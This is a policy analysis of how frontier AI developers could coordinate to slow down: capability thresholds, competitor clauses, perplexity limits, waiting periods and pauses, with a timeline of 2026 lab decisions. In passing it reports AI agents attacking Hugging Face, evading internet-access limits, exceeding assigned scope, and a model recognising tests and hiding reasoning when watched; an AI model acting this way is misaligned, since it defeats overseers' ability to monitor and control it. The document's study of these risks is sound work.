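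A model could meet either definition without meeting the other. A model that can't complete an attack alone but makes fraud and break-ins much cheaper for thousands of criminals might add enough harm to reach Google's level while staying below OpenAI's Critical level. Another model might break into hardened systems unaided but require so much money and computing power that few attackers could use it. It could reach Critical while adding little expected harm.

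The remaining policies differ even more. Meta's threshold is an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. xAI's is based on how often a model answers forbidden requests, so better refusal training would bring a model back under the limit without changing what it can do. Anthropic's policy has no formal threshold for hacking, and the company relied on its own judgement when it held back Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities.

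Alerts also make thresholds hard to compare, because a model that passes one needs closer attention but may not have reached the critical level. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, note that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the company's cyber alert that spring. Google had not found that the model reached the critical level. Two companies' models could therefore both be reported to have "crossed a cyber threshold" even if their abilities and the companies' duties were quite different.

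To set a common capability threshold, the companies would need to use the same test and cutoff score, and run the test with the same tools for the same length of time. They could keep different safeguards as long as they agreed on how to judge whether those safeguards worked.

### Competitor clauses

OpenAI's competitor clause lets it relax safeguards in response to a rival, but only after it confirms that the danger has changed, announces the adjustment, and judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic had a similar clause in 2024, which allowed weaker safeguards if a rival's behaviour made Anthropic's own contribution to the danger small. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

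A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a competitor's model has none has a sensible rationale. If criminals can already get help from one unprotected model, a second company loses sales and prevents few crimes by protecting its own. But if every company reasons this way, one company relaxing its safeguards can lead all the others to relax theirs.

Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that five companies have equally dangerous models, and each attacker has a 60 per cent chance of being able to use any given model without safeguards. If these chances are independent, the share of attackers who can use at least one model is 1 − 0.4ⁿ, where *n* is the number of unprotected models.

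| Unprotected models | Attackers with access to at least one | Added by the latest company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60 points |
| 2 | 84% | 24 points |
| 3 | 94% | 10 points |
| 4 | 97% | 4 points |
| 5 | 99% | 2 points |

The first company to drop its safeguards does most of the damage and the fifth adds almost nothing, but the last four together add 39 percentage points. Going back is also hard. Once all five have dropped their safeguards, a company that restores its own protects the public from only 2 per cent of attackers, so the companies would have to restore theirs together.

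This argument is much weaker for accidents than for misuse, where one model can substitute for another. If a rival runs agents that may break out of their test environment, a company that does the same adds a separate chance of an accident, which is nearly as large as it would be if the rival had been careful. A clause that covered only misuse would be easier to defend than one that covered every danger in the policy.

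No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. That is weak evidence of restraint, because a company can also rewrite its policy.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. Earlier versions of its policy had included this commitment, with exceptions such as the competitor clause. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead quickly.

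The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces a fixed point at which Anthropic must stop with a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models. Outsiders can now read more about the company's reasoning but have less basis for predicting what it will do.

Fudenberg and Koh's model offers some support for Anthropic's new condition that it won't pause without a significant lead. A firm that slows down alone loses growth and may not reduce the danger for long if its rival keeps racing. But the condition is hard to meet because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart. If they all adopt it, none will pause when the race is close, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety work.

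The revision also removed a firm promise to stop at a known capability level. With that promise in place, rivals could have expected Anthropic to hold back, and in an assurance problem that expectation can be enough to make them do the same. However, there is little evidence that the promise had this effect between 2023 and 2026. OpenAI and Google copied the idea of thresholds, but neither promised to stop in response to Anthropic's promise.

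Anthropic later delayed training for six weeks, which went beyond what the revised policy required. But the company told investors in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

### What developers did at their thresholds

Before 2026, developers who neared a threshold mostly added safeguards and released the model. Anthropic applied its "AI Safety Level 3" protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. These included stronger defences against jailbreaks and the theft of model weights. Two months later, OpenAI began to treat a product as High in biological risk. The two companies responded similarly to similar abilities, though each used its own definition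 of the threshold.

Developers have also changed their own safety policies. About a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders from whom its level 3 security had to protect the model weights. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability when it revised its framework in April 2025. Both changes may have corrected flaws in the original policies. But a company that changes a requirement just before it applies is assessing itself, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it fixed a mistake or changed the requirement for its own convenience.

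OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of any model at the Critical cyber level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. It also stopped part of the model's training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* puts that pause at a little more than two weeks.

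OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to a limited group. It reserved the full hacking abilities for a few testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

OpenAI's pause is the clearest case so far of a developer stopping work as a model approached the developer's own threshold. The pause was short, and OpenAI acted before it was certain that the model had crossed the threshold, as a company with a good threshold should. But the threshold may not fully explain the decision. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier, and the company might have paused after that whatever its framework required.

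OpenAI also wrote the Critical safeguards, decided that it had met them, and set the date for continuing. Outsiders tested the model but could not veto its release. Astra shows that a threshold can change how a company releases a model and perhaps delay the release by a few weeks. It is not evidence that a company would stop for long if it could not find adequate safeguards.

No rival adopted OpenAI's Critical level or promised to wait at the same point. Later that September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after another safety problem. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say this pause set the company back against its competitors, and that they make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

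### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked rival developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His proposal, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training.

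A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. Before each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = average of −ln *p* over all the tokens

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A lower score means better predictions.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The values of −ln *p* are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, which average 0.80. Perplexity is *e* to the power of 0.80, or about 2.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

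Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on the company's internal code, and Microsoft then reported a score for its own model on the same data. The table converts these scores, assuming natural logarithms. The last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
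| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

The differences look small but build up over a long text. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 makes a typical 100-token passage about 400 times as probable. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear in the last range, and fears that developers may not be testing for them. A limit on perplexity could guard against any dangerous ones before anyone had designed a test for them.

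Developers can also forecast perplexity before they train a model. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final score from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. A company could therefore learn that a planned run was likely to cross a common limit and cancel it before spending the money. A hacking test, by contrast, requires a model that already exists.

### What perplexity misses

Pachocki himself lists several problems. Developers train on different mixtures of data and measure perplexity on different texts, so their scores are not directly comparable. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also has an unknown floor, because some text is impossible to predict. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements may bring larger gains in ability.

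Two equally good models can get different scores if they split text differently. Suppose both assign the same probability *p* to a 40-byte passage, with a total −ln *p* of 8. If one splits the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 8, their scores per token are 0.80 and 1.0. Dividing by bytes instead gives both about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, suggests this measure for comparing developers. Microsoft could compare MAI-2 directly with OpenAI's models because it used the same way of splitting text and had access to OpenAI's data, which other rivals do not have.

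The most serious problem with a common perplexity limit is that perplexity measures only what a model learns in pretraining. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became much more capable in that time, mainly through training done after pretraining. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of this progress.

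A developer near a perplexity limit could gain capability without crossing it by ending pretraining early and putting the remaining compute into reinforcement learning. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to detect this, so the companies would again have to agree on tests of particular abilities. Perplexity is more promising as an early warning than as the only measure for setting a threshold.

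The proposal also lacks the details that would make it binding. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no initial limit or date. He suggests one milestone could be a successor to the tools that monitor a model's chain of thought. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

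The proposal put OpenAI at some disadvantage because publishing the scores gave rivals useful information about its progress. Microsoft followed, but Anthropic had not yet done so when thezvi wrote. He thinks securities law may explain this, since Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and was restricted in what it could disclose until 14 December.

### Limits relative to people

Altman and Brockman published their post on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay on pacing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). They propose that developers limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, and raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would mainly need to show that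 people can still monitor the model.

Altman and Brockman want to set the thresholds using perplexity and other tests. But perplexity cannot show how far a model exceeds people. In 2022, researchers found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, which were plainly less intelligent than people in most other ways. A limit relative to people would need another measure, and nobody has proposed one. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

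Monitoring is easier to put into practice. Developers could plant known kinds of misconduct in test runs and require their monitors to catch an agreed share. Rivals could then aim for a common safeguard even if they never agreed on a single score for intelligence.

### Amodei's proposal for an agency

Dario Amodei wants a law under which a qualified government agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security standards that go with them. The agency could stop a company from training or deploying a model that reached a threshold without meeting the standards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarizes the plan in detail, reports that he names CAISSI as a possible agency and prefers this approach to a cap on compute.

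This goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which in June asked for government power to block or deter the deployment of very dangerous models. It also differs from OpenAI's November proposals, in which developers would agree on the limits among themselves. A legal threshold would remove the main argument for competitor clauses within the United States, because no American rival could lawfully go ahead without the safeguards. It would still not apply to Chinese developers.

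Anthropic's lobbying casts some doubt on the offer. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm, a restriction Amodei now rejects. Amodei has promised to make his new principles a priority, so Anthropic's response to a bill containing them would test whether its position has changed.

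Critics also disagree about whom such a law should cover. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June framework applied to developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. HotAir quotes a critic who objects that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defines frontier models by the 10²⁵ figure, about 1 per cent of what today's largest models use. Small companies would have little to fear if the law kept the financial conditions, but could face heavy costs without them. Anthropic proposed eventually replacing the compute figure with a measure of capability.

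Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, raise a more basic objection in the Common Dreams report, arguing that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. Government approval could therefore let companies continue dangerous work with official backing. The same uncertainty weakens the companies' own thresholds, but a government's approval may carry more weight with the public and courts.

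An agency would at least have no model of its own to sell, but it would have to choose the thresholds, test models that their developers understand better than it does, and, whenever it blocked a model, defend that decision against a company with billions of dollars at stake. CAISI, with its small budget and no permanent leader, is not equipped to do that.

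## Shared waiting periods and pauses

A waiting period is a fixed minimum time between finishing a model and a specified use of it. It applies even to a model that passes every test, whereas a capability threshold stops a developer only after tests show that a model has reached it. Rivals that disagree about how dangerous a model is can therefore still agree to wait. They have to settle what event starts the period, what developers can and can't do during it, and who can extend it.

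### Waiting before release or internal use

The simplest rule is a minimum test period before public release. A post on the forum LessWrong, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, suggests a delay that grows by two weeks at a time until it reaches a negotiated limit, such as 12 or 24 weeks. Outside testers would use the extra time to examine each model more deeply. Starting with a short delay suits an assurance problem, because each developer can see whether the others complied before it risks a longer one.

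A release delay does not reduce the risks of internal use, because the developer can still use the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that even storing a powerful model's weights could be dangerous, because someone might steal them.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying only the release can make matters worse. While the public waits, the developer can use the unreleased model to build a stronger one. If the unreleased model has harmful aims, it may pass them on to its successor before anyone outside the company has seen either. The delay also leaves governments and independent researchers judging AI by an older model. Anthropic, for example, began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, about four months before the public could use it.

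The argument against delaying a release is weaker when the concern is misuse. AI Futures Notes accepts that holding a model back probably reduces the short-term risk that criminals will use it to build weapons or attack computers. A release also lets rivals copy a model's abilities and speed up their own research. The post still tentatively advises against delay unless the developer also slows development and internal use.

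OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must now pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, including before internal use. During research, the model runs in isolated computing environments with no live internet access. An internal safety group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The safety review ends when the reviewers are satisfied, so it doesn't guarantee testers a minimum amount of time.

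### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's November essay proposes a legally required waiting period aimed at recursive self-improvement. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that a developer that made a frontier model with much greater abilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. Human researchers would have that time to study the model, and a government agency could extend the wait.

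Anthropic is already trying a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Staff can still use the model for safety and security research during that period if Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit.

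Soon after the employees' statement of July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a much longer wait. Companies could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Because the lag would apply to every model, nobody would have to decide which ones advance the frontier, but auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research. The group thinks they could learn to do this.

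Under this rule, a model would probably reach the public before it could help build its successor, the reverse of what happened with Mythos.

In an invented example, a developer finishes a new model every 90 days, and each new model makes its researchers faster by the same percentage. The table gives the share of research output the developer would lose to these waits, compared with using each new model immediately.

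| Length of wait | If each model speeds up research by 5% | By 20% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 60 days | 3% | 11% | 22% |
| 90 days | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 270 days (about nine months) | 14% | 42% | 70% |

If each new model lets the researchers do 20 per cent more work, a 90-day wait keeps them one model behind, so they do 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83 per cent, of the work they would have done without it. A 270-day wait keeps them three models behind, so they do 1 ÷ 1.2³, or 58 per cent. The example leaves out the delay that slower research would cause to the next models.

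Anthropic's 14 days would therefore do little to slow it down, though they give its staff some practice at following such a rule. The table also supports a claim by the AI Futures Project that the lag has the largest effect when AI is speeding up its own development the most. People who doubt this will happen have less reason to oppose the rule, because if they are right, the rule will be only a small burden.

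All these waits depend on knowing when a developer finished a model. One proposal from November 2026 would have developers file a model's fingerprint with an auditor and then wait 10 days, a period that might later rise to 90. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights. Changing the weights changes the code, so the auditor can record which version the wait applies to without receiving the model.

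### Pausing when a test goes wrong

A pause stops work that is under way or about to start, often with no fixed end. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. No frontier developer stopped. Musk signed the letter and launched xAI that July. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

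Later that year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing". Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop certain research and development and notify the other developers, who would stop related work too. They would resume only after studying the danger and meeting agreed safety conditions. Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to organise this: public pressure, a contract among developers, a single auditor working for all of them, and a law.

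Notifying rivals matters because otherwise only the developer that found the danger would stop. But even if its rivals pause too, a developer that finds a danger still has to stop its own work, so it may prefer not to look too hard. A false alarm would also stop several companies at once.

The developers would also need a reliable way to tell when the danger was over. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half the time that researchers were testing it. It wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading it. A model like this might pass a second test because it had learned to recognise tests, and the pause would end too early.

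The AI Futures Project suggests a pause that auditors could check by looking at how companies use their chips. A government would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training but let them keep earning money. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what their customers produced, since either could help them build the next model.

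Once the government was ready to let training resume, it could require companies to use 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5 per cent for capability research. Publication would discourage a company from disguising capability work as safety work, because its rivals would also get the results.

Amodei opposes stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. thezvi points out that this is an objection to stopping unilaterally, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would not, his case rests on AI's benefits and his confidence that companies can build it safely.

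### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter goes furthest, because it would end the race between OpenAI and another developer instead of slowing it. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI and the other project would agree on the details.

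This promise would be hardest to apply in a close race. If OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level, OpenAI could reasonably say that neither was clearly going to finish first. It could also decide that a rival wasn't careful enough to qualify.

The table compares the main designs.

| Design | What starts it | What developers can't do | What they can still do | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
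| Shared release delay | A finished model | Release it | Use it internally | The developers, by agreement |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | A model that is ready for its next stage | Begin that stage | Continue the current stage | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The end of training for a model that advances the frontier | Use it to make later models more capable | Safety and security research | Anthropic |
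| Amodei's 60-to-90-day legal wait | A new model with much greater abilities | Use it to improve the next generation | Work that doesn't improve the next generation | A government agency |
| AI Futures Project's nine-month lag | The end of training for any model | Use it for AI research | Perhaps testing, monitoring and safety research | The US government |
| Coordinated pausing | A failed test at one developer | Related research and development | Unrelated work | The developers, an auditor or a regulator |
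| OpenAI's charter | A rival close to human-level AI | For OpenAI, compete with it | Help it | OpenAI and the rival |

Anyone with the power to extend a wait could hold a company back for a long time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would have this power. A law could partly answer this objection by limiting the extension and letting companies appeal. If companies controlled the extension themselves, each would have a reason to end the wait early when a rival came close.

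### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's August pauses over GPT-6 Astra came first. The company says it restarted its largest training run on 28 August, six days before it began releasing the model.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was playing a growing part in building its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make them safer.

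Amodei's essay committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, but not to a pause or a waiting period. Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, without halting training or technical progress. Common limits on the speed of development would require the participation of other companies in democratic countries, and probably of their governments. Amodei also wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

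President Trump answered the proposal by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

OpenAI paused a second time later in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI says it used the pause for safety and security work. It also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of its assigned work.

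Anthropic then moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

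Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse more reliably. Tech Trenches describes this hold as covering some newer models. The hold doesn't stop Anthropic from using a new model itself, so after the 14-day wait a model could help build its successor before the public had access to it. AI Futures Notes warns about this gap, although delaying release makes most sense when the concern is misuse by customers, which was Anthropic's reason for the hold.

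### What rivals did meanwhile

The table puts these decisions beside the companies' releases.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 August | OpenAI | Restarted its largest training run |
| 3 September | OpenAI | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models; cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
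| October | Meta | Released Wonder |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Released four Gemini 4 models |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 17 November | OpenAI | Released a new flagship model |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced its training delay, 14-day wait and hold on general releases |

No developer announced a pause in return for another's. Google's releases stand out because the company had one of the reasons to slow down that Amodei gave. Freedom Bunker quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* suggested in October that stronger competition from Google and Meta could complicate pacing.

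Rivals had some notice of Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches points out that the company mentioned, among the investor risks in its prospectus on 26 October, that it had recently postponed pretraining a new model for more than a month. Google released its last Gemini 4 model more than three weeks after that disclosure.

However, release dates are weak evidence of how rivals responded. A company that releases a model in November may have finished pretraining it months earlier. If Google had reacted to the prospectus by postponing its next training run, the effect might not appear in its releases until well into 2027. Google could also have slowed down privately, but that would not have reassured Anthropic.

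Anthropic's delay wasn't clearly a response to OpenAI's pauses either. Amodei described it as a precaution, and neither company promised to hold off for as long as the other did. These decisions show that a leading developer will sometimes stop for weeks without a promise from its rivals, but none led to a shared pause in the two and a half months after Amodei's first essay.

### What a delay costs

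Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but a delay of that length costs the full half only if the developer makes no progress in the meantime and its rival continues as before. In practice, some research goes on, and the rival may slow down too. If a pace of 1 means normal progress, then

lead left = lead − delay × (rival's pace − developer's pace)

The table applies this to a 12-week lead and a six-week delay.

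| Developer's pace during the delay | Lead left if the rival's pace is 1 | Lead left if the rival's pace is ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 weeks | 9 weeks |
| ⅓ | 8 weeks | 11 weeks |
| ⅔ | 10 weeks | 13 weeks |

Anthropic is somewhere below the top row because it is continuing small-scale research while it waits. These experiments could produce better methods for the January run. The next model might then arrive six weeks late but be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. Anthropic could also make up some of the delay by finishing later stages faster, though it would lose some of the benefit if it shortened the tests to do so.

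According to Mynavi News, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from its teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running a finished model to produce answers), and is moving more than 100 others. These moves could slow Anthropic's capability research after the six weeks end, but they also make the company more likely to use those weeks well.

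As progress speeds up, a developer also gives up more capability with each week of delay. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Six weeks at the new pace therefore brings about as much progress as 12 weeks at the old one, with a range of 8 to 18. How much of its lead Anthropic would lose by pausing also depends on whether its rivals have sped up.

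Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) describes a show of hands at a talk by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI. About 100 people attended, roughly 40 per cent of them employees of frontier developers. The audience typically expected a company that had fully automated its AI research to be about three months ahead and to give up a third of that lead for safety.

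A third of three months is about four weeks, so Anthropic has already announced a longer delay than this audience expected. But Kokotajlo asked about a later and more dangerous time, when each week of lead might be worth much more, so a company willing to wait six weeks in 2026 might refuse to wait four then.

The commercial cost seems to have been small so far. OpenAI released another flagship within seven weeks of the earliest possible release date for GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning it announced its delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

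### Rivals outside the arrangement

Developers who delay lose more ground if some competitors don't. Chinese developers are the usual example, but they depend partly on American progress. They train their models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, and adopt techniques that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. It estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help, about twice the present gap.

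The effect of a delay depends on what it blocks. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap between the two groups might stay the same or even widen.

If the wait instead applies to successor research, an American developer can release its new model but can't yet use it to build the next one, while a Chinese company can start learning from the released model immediately. Amodei's legal wait would therefore avoid the large gap between internal and public models that AI Futures Notes warns about, but it would help foreign rivals catch up more than a release delay of the same length would.

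A very long wait could also leave American researchers with tools no better than their rivals'. Chinese models trail by about seven to nine months, so an American developer under a nine-month wait would do its research with models roughly as good as the best Chinese ones, or slightly worse. With a 90-day wait, its research models would still be four to six months ahead.

The leading American companies might be able to restrict their use of compute and still keep most of their lead. IFP estimates that their 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If this relationship held, they could stop using half of their compute for development and lose about three months of that lead.

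The AI Futures Project puts the current American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. It thinks the US could use some of that time for safety work and speed up again if China came close. It also points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. A company that races ahead with poor security may lose its best model to a rival, so a delay used to improve security could increase the lead. Anthropic says it is using its own delay this way.

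These estimates all depend on how much China gains by copying, which nobody can measure well. Anthropic says its new defences seem to have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. A larger reduction would make Chinese developers rely more on their own research and make an American delay less damaging.

A developer outside the agreement can also undermine a waiting period by releasing a model with open weights. Suppose all the American companies agree not to use their new models for AI research for 90 days, and an outsider then publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Anyone not bound by the agreement could use that model for research immediately. The wait would achieve very little unless the companies also banned the use of outside models. The AI Futures Project's wording would include outside models, since it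 applies to all models trained within the past nine months, whoever made them.

China seems unlikely to join soon. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times calling Amodei's September proposal an attempt to restrain China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The AI Futures Project hopes China might slow down anyway for its own safety, but an American company can't count on that.

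### Ways a wait could backfire

A developer that knows a waiting period will begin when training ends could start its research early, using a partly trained copy of the model. That copy would be less capable than the finished model, but nobody would have had the waiting period to examine it. To prevent this, the waiting period would also have to cover unfinished versions once they were good enough to help with research.

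The AI Futures Project sees the same problem with its pause on training. Companies could generate large amounts of training data beforehand and use it when the pause ended. Human researchers could also keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Short notice would leave companies less time to prepare, but they need enough notice to stop safely.

A rule that covers only large advances gives developers a reason to take smaller steps. Suppose a model needs a 60-day wait if it scores at least 10 points higher than the developer's previous one. A company could avoid the wait by releasing two 6-point improvements instead of one 12-point improvement. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this. The nine-month lag doesn't have this weakness, because it applies to models of every size and ability.

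Pauses triggered by failed tests can discourage testing. If a safe model has a 10 per cent chance of failing any one test by mistake, testing it at four checkpoints during training instead of one raises the chance of an unnecessary pause from 10 per cent to 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴), assuming the mistakes are independent. A company worried about delays would test less often, and might take longer to find a real danger as a result. The developers could avoid this by committing to a test schedule before training starts, and by quickly repeating a failed test before anyone else has to stop.

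This objection matters less for a fixed wait, which applies whether or not a test finds anything. Testers can look for faults during the wait without making it longer, unless someone decides to extend it.

A long pause could also end in a burst of rapid progress. The AI Futures Project is particularly concerned about this under an international agreement, because companies might accumulate large amounts of compute without using it to improve AI. If a company doubled its compute during a one-year pause, it could complete a 12-week training run in about six weeks afterwards. It might also have a year's worth of new ideas to try. Developers would then lose part of the time the pause had gained, just as the most powerful models were arriving.

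The danger is greatest if the agreement collapses suddenly. For an international pause, the group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat modelled on nuclear deterrence. A pause among American companies would be shorter and would not need such a drastic measure. If companies kept using their chips to serve customers, they could move the chips back to training gradually, for example by raising the share for capability research from 5 per cent to 10 per cent and checking the results before raising it again.

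A common end date could also bring many models to the testers at once, with the same effect on the queue as bunched releases. Separate waiting periods, each starting when a developer finishes a model, would spread out the work. Developers under a shared pause could also spread it out by restarting a few weeks apart, but they would have to agree on who went first.

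## Checking that rivals keep their word, and what competition law allows

Developers that agree to wait need a way to check that the others are waiting too. Anthropic's delayed training run shows how little rivals can currently check. Nobody outside the company saw the original November start date or will see the run begin in January, as Tech Trenches complains. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough to start the run.

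Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its share prospectus before Amodei announced it on 30 November. The passage Tech Trenches quotes almost certainly describes the same delay, since both statements concern pretraining a new model and give protecting its weights as a reason.

The earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable because investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus. But it doesn't prove the dates. A company could truthfully report a delay of more than a month even if it had been unlikely to meet its original date.

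### Evaluators inside the company

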